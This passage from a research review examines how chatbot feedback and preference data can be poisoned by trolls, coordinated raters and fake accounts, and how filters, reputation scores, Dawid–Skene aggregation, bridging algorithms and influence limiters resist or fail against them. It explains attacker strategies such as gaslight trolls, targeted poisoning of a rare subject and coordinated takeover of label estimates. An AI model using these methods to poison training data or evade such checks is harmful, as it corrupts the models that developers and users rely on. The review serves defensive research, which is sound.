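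Low-rated workers may be scarce because customers shut them out until they left, which would mean the score worked. Or customers may approve nearly everything, in which case a high approval rate is weak evidence of good work. *A panel for lemons* (2019) examined the second possibility in five studies with 1,875 workers. Customers have some reason to be lenient, since rejecting work denies somebody their pay and may start an argument, while approving bad work mainly harms the next customer. A good rating may also have been earned by someone else, because people buy and sell worker accounts.

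### Helpers and trolls

The most direct test of reputation on chatbot feedback comes from Meta. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a classifier for unsafe messages on labels from members of the public who might lie. They called honest users helpers and the others trolls.

The researchers simulated the users so that they would know which ones were lying. They built a benchmark called SafetyMix from 30,000 messages whose correct labels they already had. Half were ordinary messages. Crowdworkers had written the other half for earlier researchers, who asked for messages that would fool a classifier, such as an insult without any rude words. Each simulated user submitted about ten messages and marked each one safe or unsafe. The training set contained only 200 messages from about 20 simulated users, half of them trolls.

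The trolls came in six types:

- Standard trolls submit ordinary messages and reverse 80% of the labels.
- Master trolls do the same with difficult messages.
- Lazy trolls submit ordinary messages and give 80% of them random labels.
- Safe trolls mark everything as safe.
- Unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only difficult unsafe messages and mark them all as safe.

The main filters began with cross-validation. Ju and colleagues split the training data into several parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on all the others and used it to predict the labels in that part. Each message's prediction therefore came from a classifier trained without that message's label, and they treated any label that disagreed with the prediction as suspect.

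An example filter removes each suspect label, whoever supplied it. A user filter calculates the share of each user's labels that are suspect and discards all labels from users above a threshold. A combined filter discards all labels from the worst users, then removes the suspect labels from everyone else.

The researchers also tried a soft filter, which gives each label a score based partly on the label and partly on the user's record:

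$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{the user's other examples})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the cross-validation classifier gave to the label the user chose. If the classifier gives a message a 70% chance of being unsafe and the user marked it safe, $f(x)$ is 0.3. The function $g$ is the average of $f$ over everything else the user submitted, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight each gets. The filter removes any label whose score falls below a cut-off.

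The same scoring could apply to a thumbs-up. If a rating scores 0.6 alone but the user's other ratings average 0.2, the combined score with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.5 would remove a rating that would have passed by itself. A rating that scores 0.4 alone would pass if the user's other ratings average 0.9, because its combined score is 0.65.

Ju and colleagues say that setting $\alpha$ to 0 turns the soft filter into the example filter. In their printed formula, setting $\alpha$ to 1 does this, and setting it to 0 ignores the label under review. Their statement fits the version described in *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which adds the example's own score to $\alpha$ times the sum of the user's other scores.

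The table gives the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so guessing would give 50%.

| Users in the training data | No filter | Example filter | User filter | Combined filter | Soft filter | Perfect troll removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Half standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
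| Half master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Half lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Half safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Half unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, the combined filter removed most of the damage. Discarding whole users did worse than judging examples one at a time, because it also discarded the fifth of the trolls' labels that were correct, and a training set of 200 was too small to lose them. The combined filter can discard fewer users because its second stage handles the false labels that remain.

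The filters also discarded a lot of good data. In the standard-troll test, only 54% of the messages that the combined filter removed were troll messages. Filtering was still worthwhile when half the users were lying, but in a population with no trolls, every filter except the soft one slightly increased the error rate.

Cross-validation could work here because most labels were correct, so a classifier trained on them tended to predict the correct label. Half the labels came from helpers, and about a fifth of the trolls' labels were also correct, which made about 60% correct overall.

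### The trolls that beat the filters

Gaslight trolls made the filters work against honest users. Every user-based filter had a higher error rate (28% to 38%) than using no filter (21%), and the example filter also did worse than no filter.

Only the trolls submitted difficult unsafe messages, so the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. The cross-validation classifier learned from the trolls' labels that these messages were safe, so its predictions matched the false labels. The example filter found 12% of the troll messages, and 71% of the messages it removed were not from trolls.

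The user filter's result is harder to understand. According to the paper's detection figures, it removed 63% of the troll messages and no others, which should have helped, yet it produced the highest error rate. Ju and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between safe and unsafe labels may be part of the general problem, but they do not explain this result. With about 20 users in each run, averages could also hide a lot of variation.

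Of the six types, gaslight trolls most resemble targeted poisoners, because they supply all the labels on a narrow kind of content. Someone who tried Hillel and colleagues' attack on a real chatbot would probably be the only person rating answers about their invented animal. A classifier trained on those ratings would predict that people like the false answer, so the attacker would look reliable. A developer can reduce this risk by training the classifier on labels from people it already trusts, but those labels would have to cover the attacker's subject.

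### Real users of BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tried the soft filter on conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of 527 user messages from 81 conversations was a good response. The researchers also scored the messages with an existing safety classifier. Bad messages were easier to find when the scores reflected the user's other messages as well than when the classifier's scores were used alone.

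This test was small and covered only what people typed, not ratings, and the researchers did not retrain a chatbot on the filtered data. The classifier dated from 2019. A current language model would judge individual messages far more accurately, so a user's history might add less.

Meta's next paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), did use ratings. The researchers trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from BlenderBot 3's users. They then applied the user filter, discarding all ratings from anyone who disagreed too often with the cross-validation predictions. The reward model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%.

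Paying for labels helped much more. A reward model trained on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered public ratings brought it to 89.2%. Filtering may have helped only a little because the filter missed most of the bad ratings, or because there were few malicious ones to find. Xu and colleagues couldn't tell which users had lied, so their result is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an organised attack.

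They also found that people who abuse a chatbot often rate it honestly. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, as it did in about a quarter of conversations. When users in these conversations liked a response, crowdworkers agreed that it was good 81% of the time, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations. When users marked a response as off topic, crowdworkers rated it about equally badly in both kinds of conversation. A reputation score based on rudeness would therefore discard many useful ratings and miss poisoners who are polite.

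### Scoring paid annotators

Later work on reputation in preference tuning has mostly studied paid annotators, who leave longer records. A developer can use reputation scores as weights instead of removing anyone. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's influence on the reward model by a reliability score, based on whether the annotator gives the same answer when a question is repeated later or reworded.

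Weighting votes by reputation can let honest annotators outvote a dishonest majority on a given subject. Suppose ten honest annotators and twelve dishonest ones rate the same pair. Unweighted, the false votes win with 55%. If the honest annotators have an average weight of 0.9 and the dishonest ones 0.3, the false share falls to 29%. Consistency is a poor basis for these weights, though, because dishonest annotators can be consistent too.

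Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated reliability by comparing annotators' choices with one another. They used these estimates to choose the preferred response in each pair and to give disputed pairs less influence. They tested this on 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. With DPO, a small Llama model's win rate against an old version of GPT-4 rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most other combinations of model and training method improved.

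Most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A developer who removed everyone below 0.4 would mainly have removed people whose reliability was still uncertain.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) allows trust to be negative. Its method learns a trust value for each person while it trains the reward model. If someone's preferences consistently oppose what the model has learned, the method reverses them, so even a troll who always lies provides some useful data. When a minority sincerely disagrees, reversing its votes is riskier than discarding them, because it trains the model to do the opposite of what the minority wants. Someone who knew about the reversal could also earn a negative trust value on purpose.

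### Most users have hardly any history

Ordinary chatbot users give far fewer ratings than paid annotators do. Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave any feedback, and they rated fewer than one in twenty of its messages. BlenderBot 3's site existed partly to collect feedback, so rates on commercial chatbots could well be lower.

Contributors who have given only a few ratings are hard to judge. Suppose honest users disagree with the company's checks 27% of the time, as often as OpenAI's labellers disagreed with one another. A rule that removed everyone who disagreed on at least two-thirds of their ratings would remove 18% of honest users with three ratings each, but fewer than one in 100,000 of those with 30. Reputation could therefore work for the few people who rate often, but the company still has to decide what to do with everyone else.

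If newcomers start with a middling score, an attacker can abandon each account as its record gets worse and open another. To deter this, WikiTrust gave newcomers a very low score. A chatbot company that did the same would ignore most of its feedback, and its model would learn mainly the tastes of frequent raters.

A contributor's behaviour could fill in some of the missing history. A programmer who accepts dozens of edits a day builds a long record within a week, although the company would still need a way to tell which acceptances were sincere.

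Comparing users fairly is also difficult. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a Meta paper on chatbots that play characters, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. Users also tended to click thumbs-up when they and the chatbot were saying goodbye. A user with an unusually high share of thumbs-ups may simply like role-play. A company should at least compare each person with others who use the chatbot for similar things, though this leaves less data for each comparison.

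Privacy law limits how much history a company can keep. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, companies should keep personal data no longer than they need it, and people have the right to have it erased in some circumstances. A moving average helps a little, because the company can update the score after each rating and then delete the rating. But the company then cannot recalculate the score if it finds that the checking method was wrong, or check whether a suspicious user concentrated on one subject.

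The same concern makes the methods harder to study. Huang and colleagues note that many public preference datasets omit annotators' identities. One of their two datasets lacked them, so they assigned the first rating of every item to one imaginary person, the second to another, and so on. Their method still usually improved the results, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from handling disputed pairs better rather than from knowing whom to trust.

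### Trust on one subject

Even a long and accurate record can mislead if the contributor lies about only one subject. For example, a contributor might rate 200 responses, ten of them about a company they want to promote. If 90% of the other 190 ratings pass the reputation system's checks and all ten slanted ones fail, the contributor's overall score is still 85.5%, better than many honest users would manage.

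With the soft filter, a user's honest ratings would help their false ones pass. A false rating that scores 0.1 on its own rises to 0.525 if the user's other ratings average 0.95 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so it passes a cut-off of 0.5. This also rewards people who build up trust in order to abuse it. A developer could limit the damage by using reputation only to remove or reduce the votes of people with bad records, and never to excuse a rating that looks false because the user has a good record.

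Another remedy is to keep a separate score for each subject. The contributor above would score zero on the company they were promoting. But 200 ratings spread over 50 subjects leave only four for each, which brings back the problem of short histories. A compromise is to start each subject's score at the contributor's overall score and adjust it as evidence on that subject accumulates.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study raters who are honest on some subjects and biased on others. They argue that if most raters on a subject are biased, no way of combining the ratings can reliably recover the truth. Suppose 80 of 100 people prefer answer A and 20 prefer B. A developer would see the same votes whether the 80 or the 20 were honest, and everyone's good record on other subjects wouldn't show which group it was. The formal proof has a gap,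 because the biased raters agree with the honest ones in one of the two cases it compares, so the ratings would differ between the cases. The simpler argument from the example still holds if the developer doesn't know whether honest or biased raters are the majority.

The developer therefore needs outside evidence on the subject itself. Ghasemi and Crowley's method checks a small random share of cases against the truth and uses the results to learn where each rater is reliable. In their simulations, it recovered the right answers even when 80% of the raters were biased, while taking the median rating did worse than making no correction.

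Random checks rarely cover a rare subject. If a company checks one rating in 1,000, and one in 10,000 concerns the attacker's subject, only about one rating in ten million will be both checked and on that subject. The company could check more often on subjects where someone has an obvious motive to lie, such as brands, elections and share prices, or where a few accounts supply most of the votes.

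## Comparing contributors with one another

Checking ratings against the correct answers is expensive, and often nobody knows the correct answers. A developer can instead give the same item to several people and look for ratings that differ from the rest. This works without gold questions, whose answers are known in advance, but contributors must rate the same items.

### Majority voting

Suppose 10% of raters are attackers and the honest raters all know the right answer. If each item gets one rating, the attackers decide 10% of the items. If five randomly chosen people rate each item and the majority decides, the attackers win only when they hold at least three of the five places, which has a probability of

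$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.0086$$

or about 0.9%. The developer pays for this with five times as many ratings per item.

The gain is smaller when honest raters make mistakes. If they are right 80% of the time, a majority of five is wrong on 5.8% of items even without attackers. Replacing a tenth of the raters with attackers who always vote for the wrong answer raises that to 13.8%.

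The calculation also assumes that raters are chosen at random. If contributors can pick what they rate, three malicious accounts can all rate the same item and outvote its two honest raters.

### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. A better method came from work on patient records, where the true answer to a question is often unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates anyway. The procedure is still a standard way to combine crowdsourced labels:

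1. Guess the true label of every item by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate the rater's error pattern, meaning how often they choose each label when the true label is, say, "good".
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is $c$ is proportional to

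$$p_c \prod_a \pi^{(a)}_{c,\,l_a}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of all items with the label $c$, $l_a$ is the label that rater $a$ chose, and $\pi^{(a)}_{c,\,l_a}$ is the estimated chance that this rater chooses it when the truth is $c$. Someone who marks everything "good" is equally likely to do so whatever the truth is, so their votes have no effect.

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve each compare the same ten pairs of chatbot responses. Ann and Ben agree on every pair, and on the first nine they are in the majority. Cal, Dee and Eve each disagree with the majority on four of those nine. On the tenth pair, Ann and Ben prefer response X and the other three prefer Y, so Y wins the majority vote.

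Measured against the majority's labels, Ann and Ben were right on nine pairs out of ten, and Cal, Dee and Eve on six. If X and Y were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of X are now

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^3 = 24$$

or a probability of 96%. The method changes the tenth label to X. In the next round Ann and Ben score 100% and the others 50%, no better than tossing a coin, and the labels stay as they are.

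This example gives each rater a single accuracy figure and each item a definite label in every round. The original Dawid-Skene method keeps a probability for each label. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) replaces these probabilities with definite labels, as this example does, and that made the method up to about eight times faster at similar accuracy.

The Dawid–Skene method can work even when most workers are spammers. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example of such a crowd in which majority voting fails however much data it gets, while the Dawid–Skene estimate still converges quickly to the truth.

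### How a group can take over the estimate

That result depends on raters making their errors independently. Sinha and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that crowd workers usually don't know one another and can't see each other's answers, but attackers who work together violate it.

Suppose ten people rate a long list of pairs. Seven are honest, work independently and are each right 70% of the time. The other three always agree with one another, and their shared answer is right half the time. The table shows the accuracy the method would estimate for each kind of rater if it used definite labels and settled ties by coin toss.

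| Round | Honest raters | Coordinated group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |

The three attackers often swing the majority, so the first round makes them look more accurate than the honest raters. They then get more weight, which lets them swing more labels. By the third round they outweigh the other seven raters combined and decide every label.

The takeover fails if the honest raters are more accurate. If they are right 84% of the time, any two of them agree on about 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's labellers did. The first round then scores the honest raters at 81% and the group at 60%, and the method soon ignores the group. Comparing raters therefore works well as a defence on clear questions but poorly on close calls, where honest people often disagree.

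Like a single reputation score, the method judges each rater on all subjects together, so a patient group could earn weight on other subjects and then use it on the one it cared about.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) also looks for coordination, using how often each pair of raters agrees. If honest raters err independently, their rates of agreement with everyone else follow a simple mathematical pattern, which coordinated raters tend not to fit. The method uses this difference to sort raters into two groups, then combines the suspect group's answers into a single vote. With two possible labels, it can in principle work with as few as five honest raters, however many attackers there are.

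Agreement rates don't show which group of raters is honest. To identify the honest group, Traganitis and Giannakis's method needs either one rater who is already trusted or an assumption that most raters are honest.

### Why agreement alone cannot establish the truth

*Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) reached a similar limit by studying workers' incentives. In its model, some workers know something about the right label and others don't. All of them want to look knowledgeable, because the customer will stop hiring workers who seem uninformed. They also share a "prejudice", a signal that is unrelated to the truth but that they can use to coordinate their answers.

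In one example, a professor has teaching assistants mark exams and judges the assistants by how well their marks agree. If the assistants expect one another to reward neat handwriting or long words, even those who understand the answers have a reason to do the same. Similarly, annotators who compare chatbot responses could settle on choosing the longer one.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, every worker is knowledgeable and honest. In the second, every worker reports the prejudice, and the labels happen to have the same distribution as in the first. A method that uses only the labels must produce the same result in both situations, so it either accepts workers who report a prejudice or rejects workers who tell the truth.

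Comparing workers can still work, because the model also has an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone) where knowledgeable workers tell the truth. Della Penna and Reid could not say which equilibrium a real crowd would settle into, but they found that a small amount of data with known answers removes the bad equilibrium. The customer can use this data to identify a few honest workers, then use their answers to judge others who labelled the same items, and so on through the crowd. Knowing the prejudice also works. For example, a developer who suspects that annotators just choose the longer response can test for that directly.

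The same argument applies to attackers who all tell the same lie.

### Agreement across divides

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach short corrections to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system tries to make a false consensus harder to produce by taking into account who agrees as well as how many. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform used a simple majority rule until 28 February 2022, then switched to a bridging algorithm, which publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same core method.

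The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is to people of any viewpoint. The last term accounts for the fact that users tend to like notes on their own side. Each user has a position $f_u$ and each note a position $f_n$ on a line that runs roughly from political left to right.

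The algorithm infers these positions using matrix factorisation, which finds the numbers that best reproduce millions of ratings. Two people who rate the same notes alike therefore end up close together. A note normally needs an $i_n$ above 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5.

The effect is easiest to see by plotting a note's ratings against the positions of the people who gave them and drawing the best-fitting line. The slope is $f_n$, and the line's height at the centre determines $i_n$. Suppose 80 users at position 0.5 all rate a note helpful and 20 users at −0.5 all rate it unhelpful. The line rises from 0 to 1 and its height at the centre is 0.5. Subtracting a typical $\mu$ of 0.17 leaves $i_n = 0.33$, so the algorithm rejects a note that 80% of raters liked. Recruiting another 1,000 supporters at 0.5 would not change the line. But if 12 of the 20 opponents had found the note helpful,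 $i_n$ would be 0.63 and the note would pass. (The real algorithm also pulls every number towards zero, which changes these figures somewhat.)

An attacker therefore needs accounts that appear to disagree with each other. In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at Stanford and X tested how hard these are to create. They simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen position, and the accounts' final positions ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. They then calculated how many further ratings from such accounts would push a note over the threshold. Fewer than ten would have been enough for 7.0% of notes with below-median scores, or 10.7% if the accounts could take more extreme positions. No note that the algorithm had already classed as unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings.

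They also found a flaw in the formula that can make a hostile vote help a note. If the note's supporters are bunched together on one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on the same side can tilt the line so that its height at the centre rises.

These results apply to the core formula without X's added safeguards. X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes together, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. After this research, X added another check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the overall one, the note stays hidden. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X samples 1% of users, an attacker needs 100 times as many accounts. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and they have not published a test of the complete system against a live attack.

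Raters can keep good notes hidden more easily than they can get bad ones published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. When about 20% of raters coordinated to vote down helpful notes from one side, almost none of those notes appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated their own side's notes, as few as 5% of raters could be enough.

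The algorithm has a filter that removes people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. It worked while bad raters were rare. Once about 12% of raters were voting down every helpful note, they changed the outcomes that the filter compares ratings against, so the filter no longer flagged them as unusual. The Dawid–Skene example failed in much the same way.

Even with only honest raters, the algorithm left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished in the baseline simulation, and more in most others. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed 1.3% of helpful notes. The two tests differed in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from how few ratings a typical note gets.

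Another limitation is that the basic model places contributors on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second, largely separate kind of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement of the second kind, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the rejected notes may have been worse. Still, a note gets no credit for winning over people who differ in their trust of health agencies if they share the same politics. Selvam and colleagues warn that with more dimensions, the algorithm might start to reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style.

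### Limiting what one voter can do

Tournesol, a non-profit project that recommends YouTube videos, limits each person's influence directly. Its users compare two videos at a time and say how strongly they would recommend one over the other, so its data resembles preference data more than Community Notes' data does. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tournesol turns these comparisons into scores. The site first fits a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to each user's comparisons separately, which gives each video a score from that user. It then puts everyone's scores on a common scale and combines them.

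One extreme score can move an average a long way, so an average would be a poor way to combine contributors' scores. Tournesol uses a method that resembles a median. Each voter pulls a video's score towards their own with a force that can't exceed their voting weight, and a further force pulls the score towards zero. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Robust Sparse Voting* that under this kind of rule no voter can change a score by more than a small amount, which the site can set.

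At Tournesol's setting, a person with one full vote can move a video's underlying score by at most 0.1, or up to about ten points on the displayed scale of −100 to 100. For each video, users whom the site has no particular reason to trust share extra voting weight of at most two full votes plus a tenth of the trusted users' total.

Tournesol also favours consensus. It aims for roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores rather than the median, so a video that half the community loves and half hates scores poorly.

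In simulations, Hoang and colleagues found that tight limits on influence protect the scores when many users are dishonest, but make the scores less accurate when most are honest. The limits apply to honest people too, so one expert who spots a serious error in a video can barely change its score. By the time of their report, over 10,000 users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos. The site is much smaller than a popular chatbot, and the researchers report no test against real attackers.

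A chatbot developer could likewise limit how much one user's ratings can change the reward model on any subject, although a group could still divide the poisoning among its members.

### Most chat responses have one rater

All these methods need several people to rate the same thing. Thousands of people may see the same note on Community Notes, but a chatbot writes each response for one user, who is usually the only person to read or rate it. With a single rating, a formula like X's cannot distinguish a good response from one that merely suited that user.

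The developer could group similar prompts and compare the ratings within each group. This might work for common questions, such as how to boil an egg, but it would do little against targeted poisoning of a rare subject, where the attackers may be the only people rating.

The company could also ask other users, instead of hired auditors, for a second opinion. If it picks them at random, attackers can't arrange to be among them, which is the strength of X's newest check. However, before sharing a conversation, the company would need to get permission or remove anything private.

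The second person may also disagree for good reasons. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan, though another reader could fairly call the recipe excellent. In the study, a model judged that only 47.9% of complaints in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human who checked 165 of these verdicts agreed with 86%. On this evidence, about half of honest complaints would be useless as general training data, and disagreement with them would not be evidence of bad faith.

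Requiring agreement across divides would also leave much of the feedback unused. In Selvam and colleagues' data, only 7.9% of the notes had been published as helpful, and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. A chatbot company with millions of ratings might be able to discard nine in ten, but the rest would mostly concern popular subjects and widely shared tastes. Small language communities would be underrepresented too. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes fewer notes in these communities, mainly because their notes get fewer ratings.

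### A model as the second rater

A language model could check every rating at little cost, and no other person would have to see the conversation. The developer could then discard votes that conflict with the model's ratings. This should stop some crude attacks. Before Hillel and colleagues poisoned their model, it rejected the invented animal about 95% of the time, so a similar model would probably have flagged the attacker's upvotes. This check would be less useful against someone promoting one decent brand over another.

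The filter's value depends on how it affects honest feedback, and two recent studies give different impressions of how much would be lost by removing that feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined users' comments in real chatbot conversations. Some of the praise was harmful to learn from because users were congratulating the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

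They also tested whether complaints help in training. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote answers that had drawn complaints. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models on the rewrites. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, and WildBench, which has longer, harder requests from real users.

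| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and hurt in all four WildBench comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. They conclude that user feedback is a noisy signal.

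Don-Yehiya and colleagues, writing in September 2026, blame the graders for much of this apparent noise. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. For a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. They then had a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions in cases where only the one that used the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed revision in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. In the rest it chose the faulty revision or called a tie, apparently because it gave too much weight to style.

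The judge tended to miss the same faults that models failed to repair on their own. In a test with errors the researchers had planted, the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions. It picked the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint.

The figures from real conversations are less reliable than those from planted errors. Another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.81 for planted errors). The study also left out praise, which an attacker can fake as easily as a complaint, and did not train any model on the feedback. Most of the complaints contained more information than a thumbs-down, but telling the models only that something was wrong still raised the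 larger one's success rate on planted errors from 86.3% to 89.7% and the smaller one's from 49.2% to 59.5%.

The two studies are compatible, because user feedback can contain a lot of noise and still reveal faults that models miss. The grading problem may explain part of the poor WildBench results, though not the praise for harmful answers.

If both are right, filtering by model agreement discards some of the most valuable feedback. The real conversations included 215 cases where the larger model needed the user's complaint to fix the problem. A filter that kept the user's view only when the judge shared it would have discarded about 140 of them. It would have kept more of the complaints about faults the model could already find, which the developer needs least. It would also let through a poisoned vote for a false claim that the judge believes.

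A stronger judge would help. On planted errors that the smaller model could fix only with feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer about 81% of the time, while the smaller model judging its own work did so 68% of the time. A company can use a stronger model as the judge when it trains a small model, but not when it trains the best model available.

It may also help if the developer shows the judge the user's complaint and asks whether it is correct, instead of asking which response is better. Liu and colleagues' results give some support for this. Their automatic judge chose the rewrite that used the complaint in 19% of cases when it was not shown the complaint and in 48% when it was. This method can't be used on a bare thumbs-down, which gives no reason. An attacker could also write a plausible but false complaint, so the judge should look up the disputed fact or run the disputed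 code before the developer trusts its answer.

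## Fake accounts, patient attackers and limits on votes

Reputation scores, test questions and majority votes all treat each account as a separate person. If accounts are easy to get, an attacker can abandon any account that gets a bad record, spread ratings across so many accounts that none receives enough test questions to fail, and outvote the honest contributors.

### Why fake accounts are hard to rule out

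John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He studied computer networks with no central authority, where participants can only show that they are separate by each doing a task that uses a lot of resources, such as solving a puzzle. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pose as ten participants. If participants don't all have to do the task at the same moment, the attacker can repeat it and claim any number of identities. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to verify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

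A chatbot company is a central authority because it decides who gets an account. But it still has to find something that nearly every honest person has and an attacker can't easily get hundreds of.

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied which reputation systems can resist an attacker who adds fake accounts. In their model, participants state how far they trust one another, and the system uses this network of trust to score each participant. They proved that no useful system can resist fake accounts if its scores depend only on the pattern of trust and it treats everyone alike. The attacker can copy the whole network using fake accounts that trust one another exactly as the real ones do. One of the fakes then has the same position as the most trusted real participant, so the system gives both the same score.

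A system can avoid this result by calculating trust outwards from accounts it knows are genuine. Trust can then reach fake accounts only through the attacker's own account, so under suitable rules those accounts don't increase the attacker's score. Tournesol, a video-recommendation site, does roughly this, starting from people with email addresses at trusted domains, who can then vouch for others. Chatbot users don't vouch for one another, but a company could start from people whose identity it has checked, such as its paid annotators, and limit the combined weight of everyone else.

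### The influence limiter

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami (2007) showed in *The Influence Limiter* how a system can tolerate fake accounts by making each account earn its influence. They considered a site that predicts whether someone will like an item, such as a film, and adjusts the prediction as other people's ratings arrive. Each rater has a reputation $R$, which starts close to zero. If a rating would normally change the prediction from $p$ to $q$, the system moves only part of the way:

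$$\text{new prediction} = (1-\beta)\,p + \beta\, q, \qquad \beta = \min(1, R)$$

Later the person watches the film and says whether they liked it. The system records this as $y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and adds the following to the rater's reputation:

$$\beta\left[(p-y)^2 - (q-y)^2\right]$$

An account's reputation rises if its rating would have made the prediction more accurate and falls if it would have made it less accurate. Suppose the system predicts a 50% chance that a person will like a film, and a new account with a reputation of 0.001 submits a rating that would raise the prediction to 90% at full influence. The system raises it by only 0.04 percentage points. If the person likes the film, the account's reputation grows by 24%, and if not, it shrinks by 56%. The account needs 33 successes of this size to reach full influence.

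An account gains no more reputation than the improvement it makes to the predictions, and it loses at least as much as the harm it does. The harm it does can therefore exceed the good by at most its starting reputation. A thousand fake accounts that each start with a reputation of 0.001 can together do a net harm of at most 1, which is the error from one completely wrong prediction.

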